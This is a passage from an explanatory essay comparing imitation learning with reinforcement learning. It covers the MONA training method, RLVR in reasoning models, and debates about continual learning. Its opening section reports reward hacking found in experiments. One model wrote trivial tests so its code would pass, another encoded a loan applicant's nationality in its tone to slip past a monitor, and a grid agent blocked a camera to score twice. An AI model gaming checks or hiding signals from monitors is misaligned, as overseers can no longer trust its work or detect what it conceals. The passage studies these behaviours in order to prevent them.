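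MONA will still usually collect less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, missing such a move would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy the overseer can't understand might be brilliant or might be exploiting an error in the reward.

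### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to solve programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten test cases, then wrote code that earned reward for passing them. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve.

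With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to make the tests trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model, trained with the same ratings, wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. This result held across ten training runs of each method.

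In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

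The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above this limit, although the monitor rarely flagged a problem. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the swap didn't affect its performance.

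In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect that earlier safety training had made it less likely to mention nationality openly. If so, removing the monitor's penalty wouldn't be enough to prevent this kind of hidden signal.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a simple simulated agent on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this trick, while one trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that had already learned it, so it can remove such strategies as well as prevent them.

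Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to vary how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Looking further ahead helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's approval was noisy, but it also made camera-blocking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate setting performed well without any hacking, but a developer would have to find that setting without knowing which hacks are possible.

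### What MONA gives up

In the programming test, the system restricted by MONA scored lower than the unrestricted system on the measure used in training, but did better at the real task. This is good news for the competitiveness of restricted systems wherever a developer can't write down an accurate reward. But a developer who compares systems only by the training score would still choose the unrestricted one, which cheats.

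MONA doesn't stop tricks that fit in a single step. In the programming test, the model could write code that recognizes each expected test case and returns a stored answer, and short-sighted training would reward this too. MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to evaluate, which may severely limit a very capable system.

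The protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the approval depended on the result. The summaries soon began signaling nationality through their tone again, because the tone influenced the copy's decisions. Asking a prediction market to forecast the outcome could fail in the same way, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without mentioning it. In the extreme case, if an overseer waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

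Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. A commenter on an earlier argument about such methods asked why training would select a model that reasons about how a person would pursue a goal, instead of one that adopts the goal itself. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. They recommend against training current systems with it, because those systems still pose limited risks and better monitoring is a simpler response.

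Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the overseer is imperfect. The original experiment calculated approval from a policy that already performed the task correctly, which no one has for a hard problem. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers trained on examples, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The first two rows below are his reading of the data released with the original experiment.

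| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The run with learned approval lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original used about a million, so the fall from 99.9% to 11.9% is not a fair measure of how much performance is lost with a realistic overseer. More training might restore the intended behaviour or bring back the hacking. Heath also ran most settings only once. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

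MONA therefore mainly needs good approval, and amplification could be one source of it. A person working with many copies of the model could judge steps they would misjudge alone, which would let the agent learn strategies further beyond human ability. But MONA would then depend on the same unproven assumption as Christiano's original plan, that people can understand hard problems by dividing them up.

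## How much reinforcement learning adds in reasoning models

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so training doesn't have to rely on an overseer's approval. Developers use such checks to turn base models into reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Since a base model is close to an imitator, comparing it with the reasoning model built from it gives the most direct evidence of how much capability a developer gives up by stopping at imitation.

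Base models no longer imitate only people, which somewhat complicates the comparison. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, including solutions from reasoning models. A base model that learns from those solutions gets some of the benefits of reinforcement learning indirectly.

### Training on an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reinforces outputs that pass an automatic check. For example, if the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360, RLVR reinforces outputs that give the correct answer, 24.

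1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models read and write.)
2. A program compares each final answer with 24. Suppose two solutions are right. They get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. For a programming problem, the checker would run the model's code on a set of tests.
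3. The training algorithm compares each solution with the rest of the group. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely, in proportion to these scores. The process then repeats with other problems.

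The check doesn't cover the reasoning, so a solution that reaches 24 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward. If all eight solutions fail, they all score zero in step 3 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems for high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

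### How it differs from iterated amplification

RLVR and iterated amplification both train a model to match a slower, more capable version of itself. In amplification, the slower version is a person working with copies of the model. In RLVR, it is the model itself, with time to write thousands of tokens and make several attempts.

Amplification and RLVR differ mainly in where the model's training objective comes from. Christiano and colleagues compared amplification to Expert Iteration, a method closely related to AlphaGo Zero's training. Expert Iteration has an external objective, such as winning the game, whereas amplification's standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person divides the question and combines the results. RLVR also has an external objective, and its checker supplies the outside correction that was missing from Yudkowsky's example of the Go-playing RNN.

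When a program can check answers, RLVR can grade millions of them without using any human time. But no program can grade answers to the open-ended questions that amplification was meant for.

After training, an amplified model answers immediately, while a reasoning model still writes out its steps, which takes extra computation for every question.

A developer can also combine the two methods. A person or another model gives the model hints until it solves a problem, and the developer then trains it on the solution with the hints removed. As in amplification, the model learns to do alone what it could do only with help, but here an automatic check confirms the answer.

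*Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, an essay by an AI researcher, explains why developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitation helps at first because it gets the model to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. After that, the model does better by learning only from its own attempts, because its strengths, like the block-stacking robot's, differ from people's.

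### What repeated attempts reveal

A model that fails a problem once might solve it on the tenth try. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula is the same as for best-of-n sampling:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. This only helps if something can pick out the right answer. Tests can do that for code, but a user who can't check the answers has 64 candidates, of which about three are correct.

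RLVR checks answers during training instead of when the model is used. The developer needs a checker for the training problems, but the trained model can then answer similar problems correctly on the first attempt, even for users who have no checker.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A problem with one correct answer out of 256 gets a pass@128 of 50%, for example. They then average the results over all the problems.

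Average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, can fall even as the model gets better at answering on the first attempt. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve B.

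### Does reward create ability or concentrate it?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most were from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models trained with RLVR were much better on a single attempt, but the original models generally caught up and overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem.

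The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

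The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on new problems. The next 300 mainly helped with the training problems, while the model lost the ability to solve some new problems.

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but doesn't give it new ways to reason.

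Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's success. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to problems it rarely solved. Five of the six problems they could judge had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

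The pattern has exceptions. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 competition problems, most of the RLVR models Yue and colleagues trained stayed slightly ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did. They also reported that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but tested this on only two problems.

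Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and it solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So imitation can give a model new abilities if its teacher is good enough. But DeepSeek-R1 became good enough partly through reinforcement learning, whereas in iterated amplification the better teacher would have to be a person working with copies of the model.

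### Evidence for new abilities

A model can gain some solutions and lose others during training, so its pass@256 can fall even if it learned something new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training focuses mostly on problems where pass@256 has almost no room to improve.

If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is practically 100%. More training on that problem can make success more reliable but can't raise pass@256. It can also make the model's answers less varied, which hurts on other problems. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from the fifth to the twentieth epoch raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

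Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. They also trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

The second result is stronger evidence. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so the base model would also solve some of its "unsolvable" problems if it tried again. This kind of luck doesn't explain why the average over a whole benchmark rose.

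The same caution applies to *KARL* (2026), which describes a search agent trained with reinforcement learning. The starting model failed some of the tasks that took it the most steps in all 16 attempts, and the trained agent solved more than 20% of those failed tasks at least some of the time. But a model with a 1.4% chance of solving each failed task per attempt would solve 20% of them in another 16 attempts without further training.

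The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used a family of programming tasks that the starting model never solved. Ordinary RLVR couldn't improve the model because every attempt earned the same reward of zero. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test the code passed, which moved the model away from total failure, then rewarded only code that passed every test. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps, then discovered the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

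Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on whether people judge the model by single steps or by whole problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is 10⁻²⁰, so no realistic number of attempts would find it. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. It is using the same skills more reliably, but it can now solve a problem it had almost no chance of solving before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) judges by whole problems, and argues that RLVR creates new abilities by training on small tasks the model can already solve and building them into longer chains of reasoning.

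Whole problems matter more for competition with an unrestricted optimizer, because a user who needs the 20-step solution can't use a model that gets it right once in 10²⁰ attempts. But an imitator might catch up if it could check each step. It could then retry each step until it was right, which would take about ten attempts per step, or 200 in total. The debate experiments showed that checking individual steps is much harder than checking a final answer.

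*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of chess puzzles, found that on harder puzzles reinforcement learning more often brought out correct moves that the model hadn't produced before, but also more often strengthened wrong ones. The model still had trouble with solutions more than five moves long. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities as unresolved, and suggests that the answer may depend on how hard a task is for the base model. Reward mostly improves reliability on tasks the model can already do, and may add new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

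### Getting more out of the base model

If reward mostly concentrates existing ability, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing without reward. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by favouring whole solutions that have high probability under the base model.

They raise the probability of each complete solution to a power, usually 4, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a base model gives one solution a probability of 40% and two others 30% each. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 61%, 19% and 19%.

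Low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model less random, instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose the two 30% solutions begin with the same word. That word has a 60% chance of coming first, and low-temperature sampling with the same power raises this to 84%. The method then usually misses the most likely solution, because it favors the more common first word regardless of how likely each complete solution is.

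A computer can't list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and has the base model rewrite everything after that point. It keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours text to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens and never checks whether the answer is correct.

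| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one final answer | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, reinforcement learning raised the base model's score by 28.9 percentage points. Low-temperature sampling alone raised it by 19.4 points, and Karan and Du's sampling method raised it by 25.2. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning in this experiment therefore came from making the model's choices less random. Karan and Du's method beat reinforcement learning at programming, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems.

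Karan and Du's method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy with a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster. Neither version needs a checker, so an imitator could also use either one on questions for which no checker exists.

The sampling method does much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems with models limited to 8,192 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the sampling method did no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token. It also made the model more likely to repeat itself or reach the token limit before answering. On the easier MATH500 problems, the sampling method improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points but stayed roughly 8 to 12 points behind reinforcement learning in all three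 pairs of models.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that made the difference. At each token, they compared the top choices of the base model and the trained model. Where these differed, they used the trained model's choice, and otherwise they let the base model continue.

| Method, 120 AIME problems | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
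| Base model's own favourite token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favourite token wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, roughly 250 in an average solution, but this was enough to produce about 90% of the improvement. Beginning with "Alright", as the trained model does, accounted for about a third of the improvement, perhaps because it led the base model into a more careful style. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

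This combination also kept much of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution, but it couldn't make the few decisions that kept the solution on track. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model's internals. It finds that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing which outputs the model favours, and leaves the model's internal representation of its errors largely unchanged.

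This is encouraging for imitation, because 250 decisions are much less to learn than a whole solution. But in the experiment those decisions came from a model trained on reward. An imitator would have to learn them from people, who seldom write down why they dropped one approach and tried another. The models were also small and briefly trained compared with those of leading developers, so the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning could be larger in frontier models.

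### How much a reward can teach

In a 2026 online debate about where language models get their abilities, one side argued that imitation still supplies most of them. Part of the argument concerns how little information a reward contains. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit per attempt, and it provides that much only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average falls to

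−0.01 · log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 · log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Solutions from the trained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged 6,504 tokens, so the reward provided at most about 0.00015 bits of information per token. Imitation provides information at every token, because training compares the model's prediction with what the person wrote. If the average token of human text contains two bits that the model didn't predict, imitation provides about 13,000 times as much information per token.

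The argument also compares how far each kind of training moves the model towards a correct answer. Suppose a problem has a single correct solution of 20 tokens, and the model chooses each token from 100,000 options. An untrained network would write that solution with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If imitation raises the probability to 0.1%, it has multiplied it by 10⁹⁷, or 322 doublings. If reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, that adds only about ten doublings.

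Critics replied that not all information is equally useful. Imitation teaches a model which pastry a bakery is known for, along with many other facts that don't help it reason. A good strategy for solving problems may take very little information to describe, just as a few hundred lines of code can contain a learning algorithm. One commenter also asked why companies would spend so much on reinforcement learning if it taught models so little. The usual answer was that imitation has diminishing returns. Once a model has been trained on most of the useful text, a little training aimed at what customers want can be more valuable than more imitation.

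The defenders of imitation accepted that reward matters a great deal in practice. They were asking which kind of training contributes more to the finished model, and the answer is probably imitation. But a developer deciding whether to stop at imitation needs to know how much more useful reward would make the model. Raising the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to 90% takes about ten doublings, and it turns a model that is of little use without a checker into one that is reliable enough to be a product.

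The two sides also disagreed about what readable reasoning shows. Reward doesn't require a model to reason in ordinary language, so extensive reinforcement learning might be expected to make its reasoning unreadable. Most of it is still readable, which suggests that reward has changed the models much less than imitation has. Critics answered that readable reasoning is weak evidence about how much a model's thinking has changed, since a mathematician also writes in familiar words after an insight that changed how they think.

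### Training or longer thinking?

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use extra thinking time well. OpenAI's AIME charts for o1, its first reasoning model, allow a rough comparison of training and thinking. Giving the model 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from about 33% to 66%. Letting the trained model use 100 times as much computation to think raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, the same gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

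In one comparison of a base model with its reasoning version, reinforcement learning noticeably improved performance for answers of the same length. Most of the gain, however, came from reasoning for about 30 times longer. The base model couldn't have used that much reasoning productively, and it needed reward to learn how.

How much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer thinking varies by task. In Karan and Du's experiment on MATH500, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49.6% to 78.5%, although the average solution grew only from 600 to 671 tokens. On the harder AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues used, solutions doubled in length. Longer thinking probably matters most on problems where a first approach often fails and the model needs time to notice and try another.

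The distinction affects cost because a developer pays for training once, while longer thinking adds a cost to every answer. An imitator that learned to use long reasoning well, for example from recordings of experts thinking aloud, might recover much of the gain without reinforcement learning. It would still cost as much to run as its rivals, and the developer would also have to pay for the recordings.

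Leading developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did at first. In the earliest reasoning models, it may have added only about 1% to the cost of training. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much computing power as the initial training on text. In the 2026 debate, guesses at reinforcement learning's share of training compute across the industry ranged from 20% to more than half. Neither guess is reliable, because the lower one came from an AI system's reading of public information and nobody could remember a good source for the higher one.

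Once the two kinds of training cost the same, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Previously, the same increase added almost nothing to the total. This led to predictions in late 2025 that gains from reinforcement learning would soon slow down. Those predictions depended on developers continuing to get about the same improvement from each tenfold increase, which better algorithms or better training problems could change.

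### The leading systems in late 2026

The strongest systems in mathematics and programming in late 2026 are all reasoning models trained with reward. This is good evidence that adding reward to an imitator makes it more competitive, but it doesn't show by how much, because no developer has published results for a comparable system trained only by imitation.

Mathematics and programming are also poor subjects for separating the two contributions, because they offer a huge supply of human examples to imitate and also allow answers to be checked automatically. Some people expect that automatic checks alone will eventually let language models master subjects far from anything humans have worked on, as self-play did in Go. Others point out that nobody has demonstrated this with a language model.

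Recent mathematical results have not settled how much reinforcement learning adds. For example, an AI system produced a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians could follow the argument using concepts they already had, which defenders of imitation take as a sign that the model mostly rearranged human knowledge. Critics reply that human discoveries also often consist of one small new idea that connects familiar ones.

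A fair test would start with two copies of the same large base model and give both the same additional budget. One developer would spend it on reinforcement learning, and the other on recordings of human experts, better sampling and search. Both systems would then get the same computation for each answer. The second developer would also have to exclude solutions written by reasoning models, because otherwise the test would again measure what another system had learned through reinforcement learning. Excluding these solutions is getting harder as more of them appear on the web.

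## Can an imitator keep learning for months?

A person who joins an unfamiliar field may need help with everything in the first month and be an expert five years later. A language model lacks continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill while in use, so it mostly stays as it was when its developer finished training it. It can use the text in its context window, which is all it can read at one time, but it keeps nothing after a conversation ends unless other software saves notes for it.

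This gap led to a newer objection to imitators. A model that learns to copy an expert may gain the expert's present skills but not the ability to learn more. Over a months-long project, the expert would then surpass it, as would any rival AI that can learn.

### Wyeth's proposal

The objection came up in 2025, in response to adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, a plan that Cole Wyeth had worked out with Abram Demski. The plan resembles iterated amplification, but the extra ability comes from a separately trained AI instead of from copies of the model.

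1. A person takes advice from an AI slightly smarter than they are, under strict rules meant to ensure that the advice won't harm them on average.
2. Imitation learning trains a new model to act as the person and the adviser act together.
3. The new model takes the person's place, consults a smarter adviser, and the process repeats.

Under the strictest rules, the adviser can only prove statements the person chooses, and a separate program checks the proofs. The adviser can influence the person only by withholding a proof. In one of Wyeth's examples, the person can take $6 or gamble on a random draw from ten numbers, each of which pays either $10 or nothing. The person can't work out which numbers pay. If the adviser proves seven of them do, the gamble is worth at least $7 on average, so the person should take it. If the adviser proves only five, the person may do better to keep the $6, because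 the other five could all pay nothing.

The second step relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitating people is probably safe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this step carries a "horrific capability tax". He argued that a person can keep figuring things out for years but an AI imitating them can't, so each round of imitation would lose that ability.

Wyeth answered that he mainly feared AI systems that can cope with situations unlike their training. He thought there was much less to fear if nobody learns to build such systems, and he saw no reason for imitators to lag far behind if somebody does. Byrnes thought the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations might be limited to systems that don't imitate. For example, if no human had ever played Go, imitation couldn't produce a Go program, but self-play still could.

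Wyeth later came to doubt his plan for a different reason. A language model can store the results of so much calculation during training that it is hard to limit what an adviser can work out.

### From 2500 to 3500

Byrnes turned the disagreement into a test using AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also taught itself chess.

1. Train AlphaZero by self-play until its Elo rating is 2500, about grandmaster level, then stop.
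2. Train a second network on the record of that improvement, including any saved versions of AlphaZero from along the way.
3. Freeze the second network's weights and allow it no self-play.
4. Have it continue the improvement by inference alone until it plays at 3500.

A player rated 3500 should score about 99.7% against one rated 2500, so the last step takes far more than refining what the record already contains. Byrnes felt very strongly that this step would fail. He considered it the same kind of task as imitating a person who goes from being confused about a new subject to being an expert in it over several months.

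The writer Gwern replied that Byrnes overestimated how hard it is to get a neural network to search. A language model can write out a Go position, with an estimate of how good each move is, in several hundred tokens. A context window of 200,000 tokens fits about 200 such positions, enough to examine 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model can then write down revised estimates for the original position and train on them, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. It can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Gwern expected the method to be inefficient but workable.

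Byrnes had no real quarrel with Gwern's design, because it changes the weights. His point was that something has to change them.

Wyeth at first called Byrnes's claim about the second network "certainly false". When he realized that Byrnes also meant future imitators, he said it would work, provided the imitator had AlphaZero's simulator and played about as many games.

| | Weights during use | Simulator | New games | Reaches 3500? |
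|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's test | Frozen | None | None | No |
| Gwern's system | Updated after each search | Writes out positions itself | As many as it needs | Yes, in principle |
| Wyeth's future imitator | Left open | Same as AlphaZero's | About as many as AlphaZero | Yes |

So nobody defended the original claim for an ordinary network with frozen weights and no new games. The remaining dispute is about how much a system can learn for itself and still count as an imitator.

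### Why Byrnes thinks learning can't be copied

In March 2026, Byrnes published a longer argument that imitation can't teach a system how to keep learning. He uses "learning" to mean building new ways to understand the world, each resting on earlier ones, not just keeping track of facts. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old world expert without the twenty years in between. He also imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a virtual world for 100 years. He expects they would come out with new sciences, and he doubts that language models with very long context windows would.

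Byrnes's main example is a network trained on a record of a reinforcement learner going from random play to mastery of the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The network can learn to play as the learner did at any point in the record. Byrnes says that with frozen weights, the network would not keep improving over the next ten million moves, whereas the learner would.

An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would eventually find the learner's own algorithm and run it, but practical training searches only the functions that one type of network can compute with fixed weights. The learner changes its weights millions of times, and each change depends on the ones before. Byrnes sees no practical way to find the result without making those changes, and a system that makes them is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

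In the same way, he thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics. He doesn't think it can imitate the month of study itself in a way that would also let it imitate Joe spending years building a new field.

He says this argument doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also accepts that a model can imitate a small number of learning steps within its context window, so it might match what a group of geniuses achieves in one minute. In the comments, he adds that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen network to keep learning either.

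### Objections to the argument

Several commenters pointed out that a language model can write down what it works out and read it later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning internally. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training text and then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window. The model would have to make sense of a sentence about eigenvectors, without having learned what a matrix is, in the short calculation that produces the next token, and then start again for the token after that. Its own notes wouldn't solve the problem, because it would have to read those from scratch too. The short-lived scientists in Christiano's tree also have to catch up on earlier work, but they have a day to do it.

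One commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, such as a sentence about matrices that makes the next idea easy to absorb. He agreed that current models are bad at this. But he thought AI research could be automated without needing a new field comparable to linear algebra, since the fields it draws on are already well developed. This is a good reply to doubts about whether imitators can compete, because an imitator only has to learn as much as the work requires.

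Another commenter argued that the obstacle is the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, rather than imitation. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can simulate only about as many successive learning steps as it has layers. This considerably weakens the objection to imitators, because a transformer trained by reinforcement learning has the same limit if its weights are frozen. An imitator falls behind only if a rival can learn during use in a way that imitators can't adopt.

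Some published experiments seem to contradict Byrnes. Researchers have trained networks on the learning histories of reinforcement learners, and the networks then improve during use even though their weights are frozen. Byrnes suspects that the networks picked up good strategies from the later parts of those histories rather than learning how to learn, much as someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video-game boss may then do it in two. He proposed cutting off the training data before the reinforcement learner reaches its best performance and checking whether the network gets better than anything in the data. A commenter who had cited one of these papers as a counterexample conceded that he had misread its graph.

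In one small, informal test, an imitator did keep learning beyond the length of its training examples. A commenter trained a recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The training examples lasted 50 plays, and the network kept learning successfully up to the 100th. But keeping score of a few machines is much easier than building concepts on top of each other, so this is only weak evidence about months of research.

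Byrnes's position is also hard to test with ordinary work. When a commenter suggested that spending eight hours finding one's way around unfamiliar code involves some learning, Byrnes answered that someone who had already read two billion lines of code wouldn't need to learn anything new to do that. He may be right, but if so, success at such tasks isn't evidence against his position. The linear algebra experiment could provide such evidence, but he said nobody had done it.

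### What notes and long contexts achieve

Recent benchmarks measure how much current systems gain from experience when their weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names and inconsistent formats, and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A system that remembers what it found should need fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system learned is no longer true.

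To separate learning from existing skill, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, gained 25.4% of the points that memory could have added. For comparison, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead of the whole history. ACE, a more elaborate memory system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run.

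Experience therefore helps, but these systems missed about three quarters or more of the possible improvement. They often held on to conclusions from early problems even after feedback showed they were wrong. Developers have released stronger models since, so current models may do better. The tested models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so in mid-2026 the imitator's rivals were not good at learning from experience either.

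*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on longer assignments. Its 120 tasks come from professional work, and each has five levels. A system must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on what it learned earlier. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

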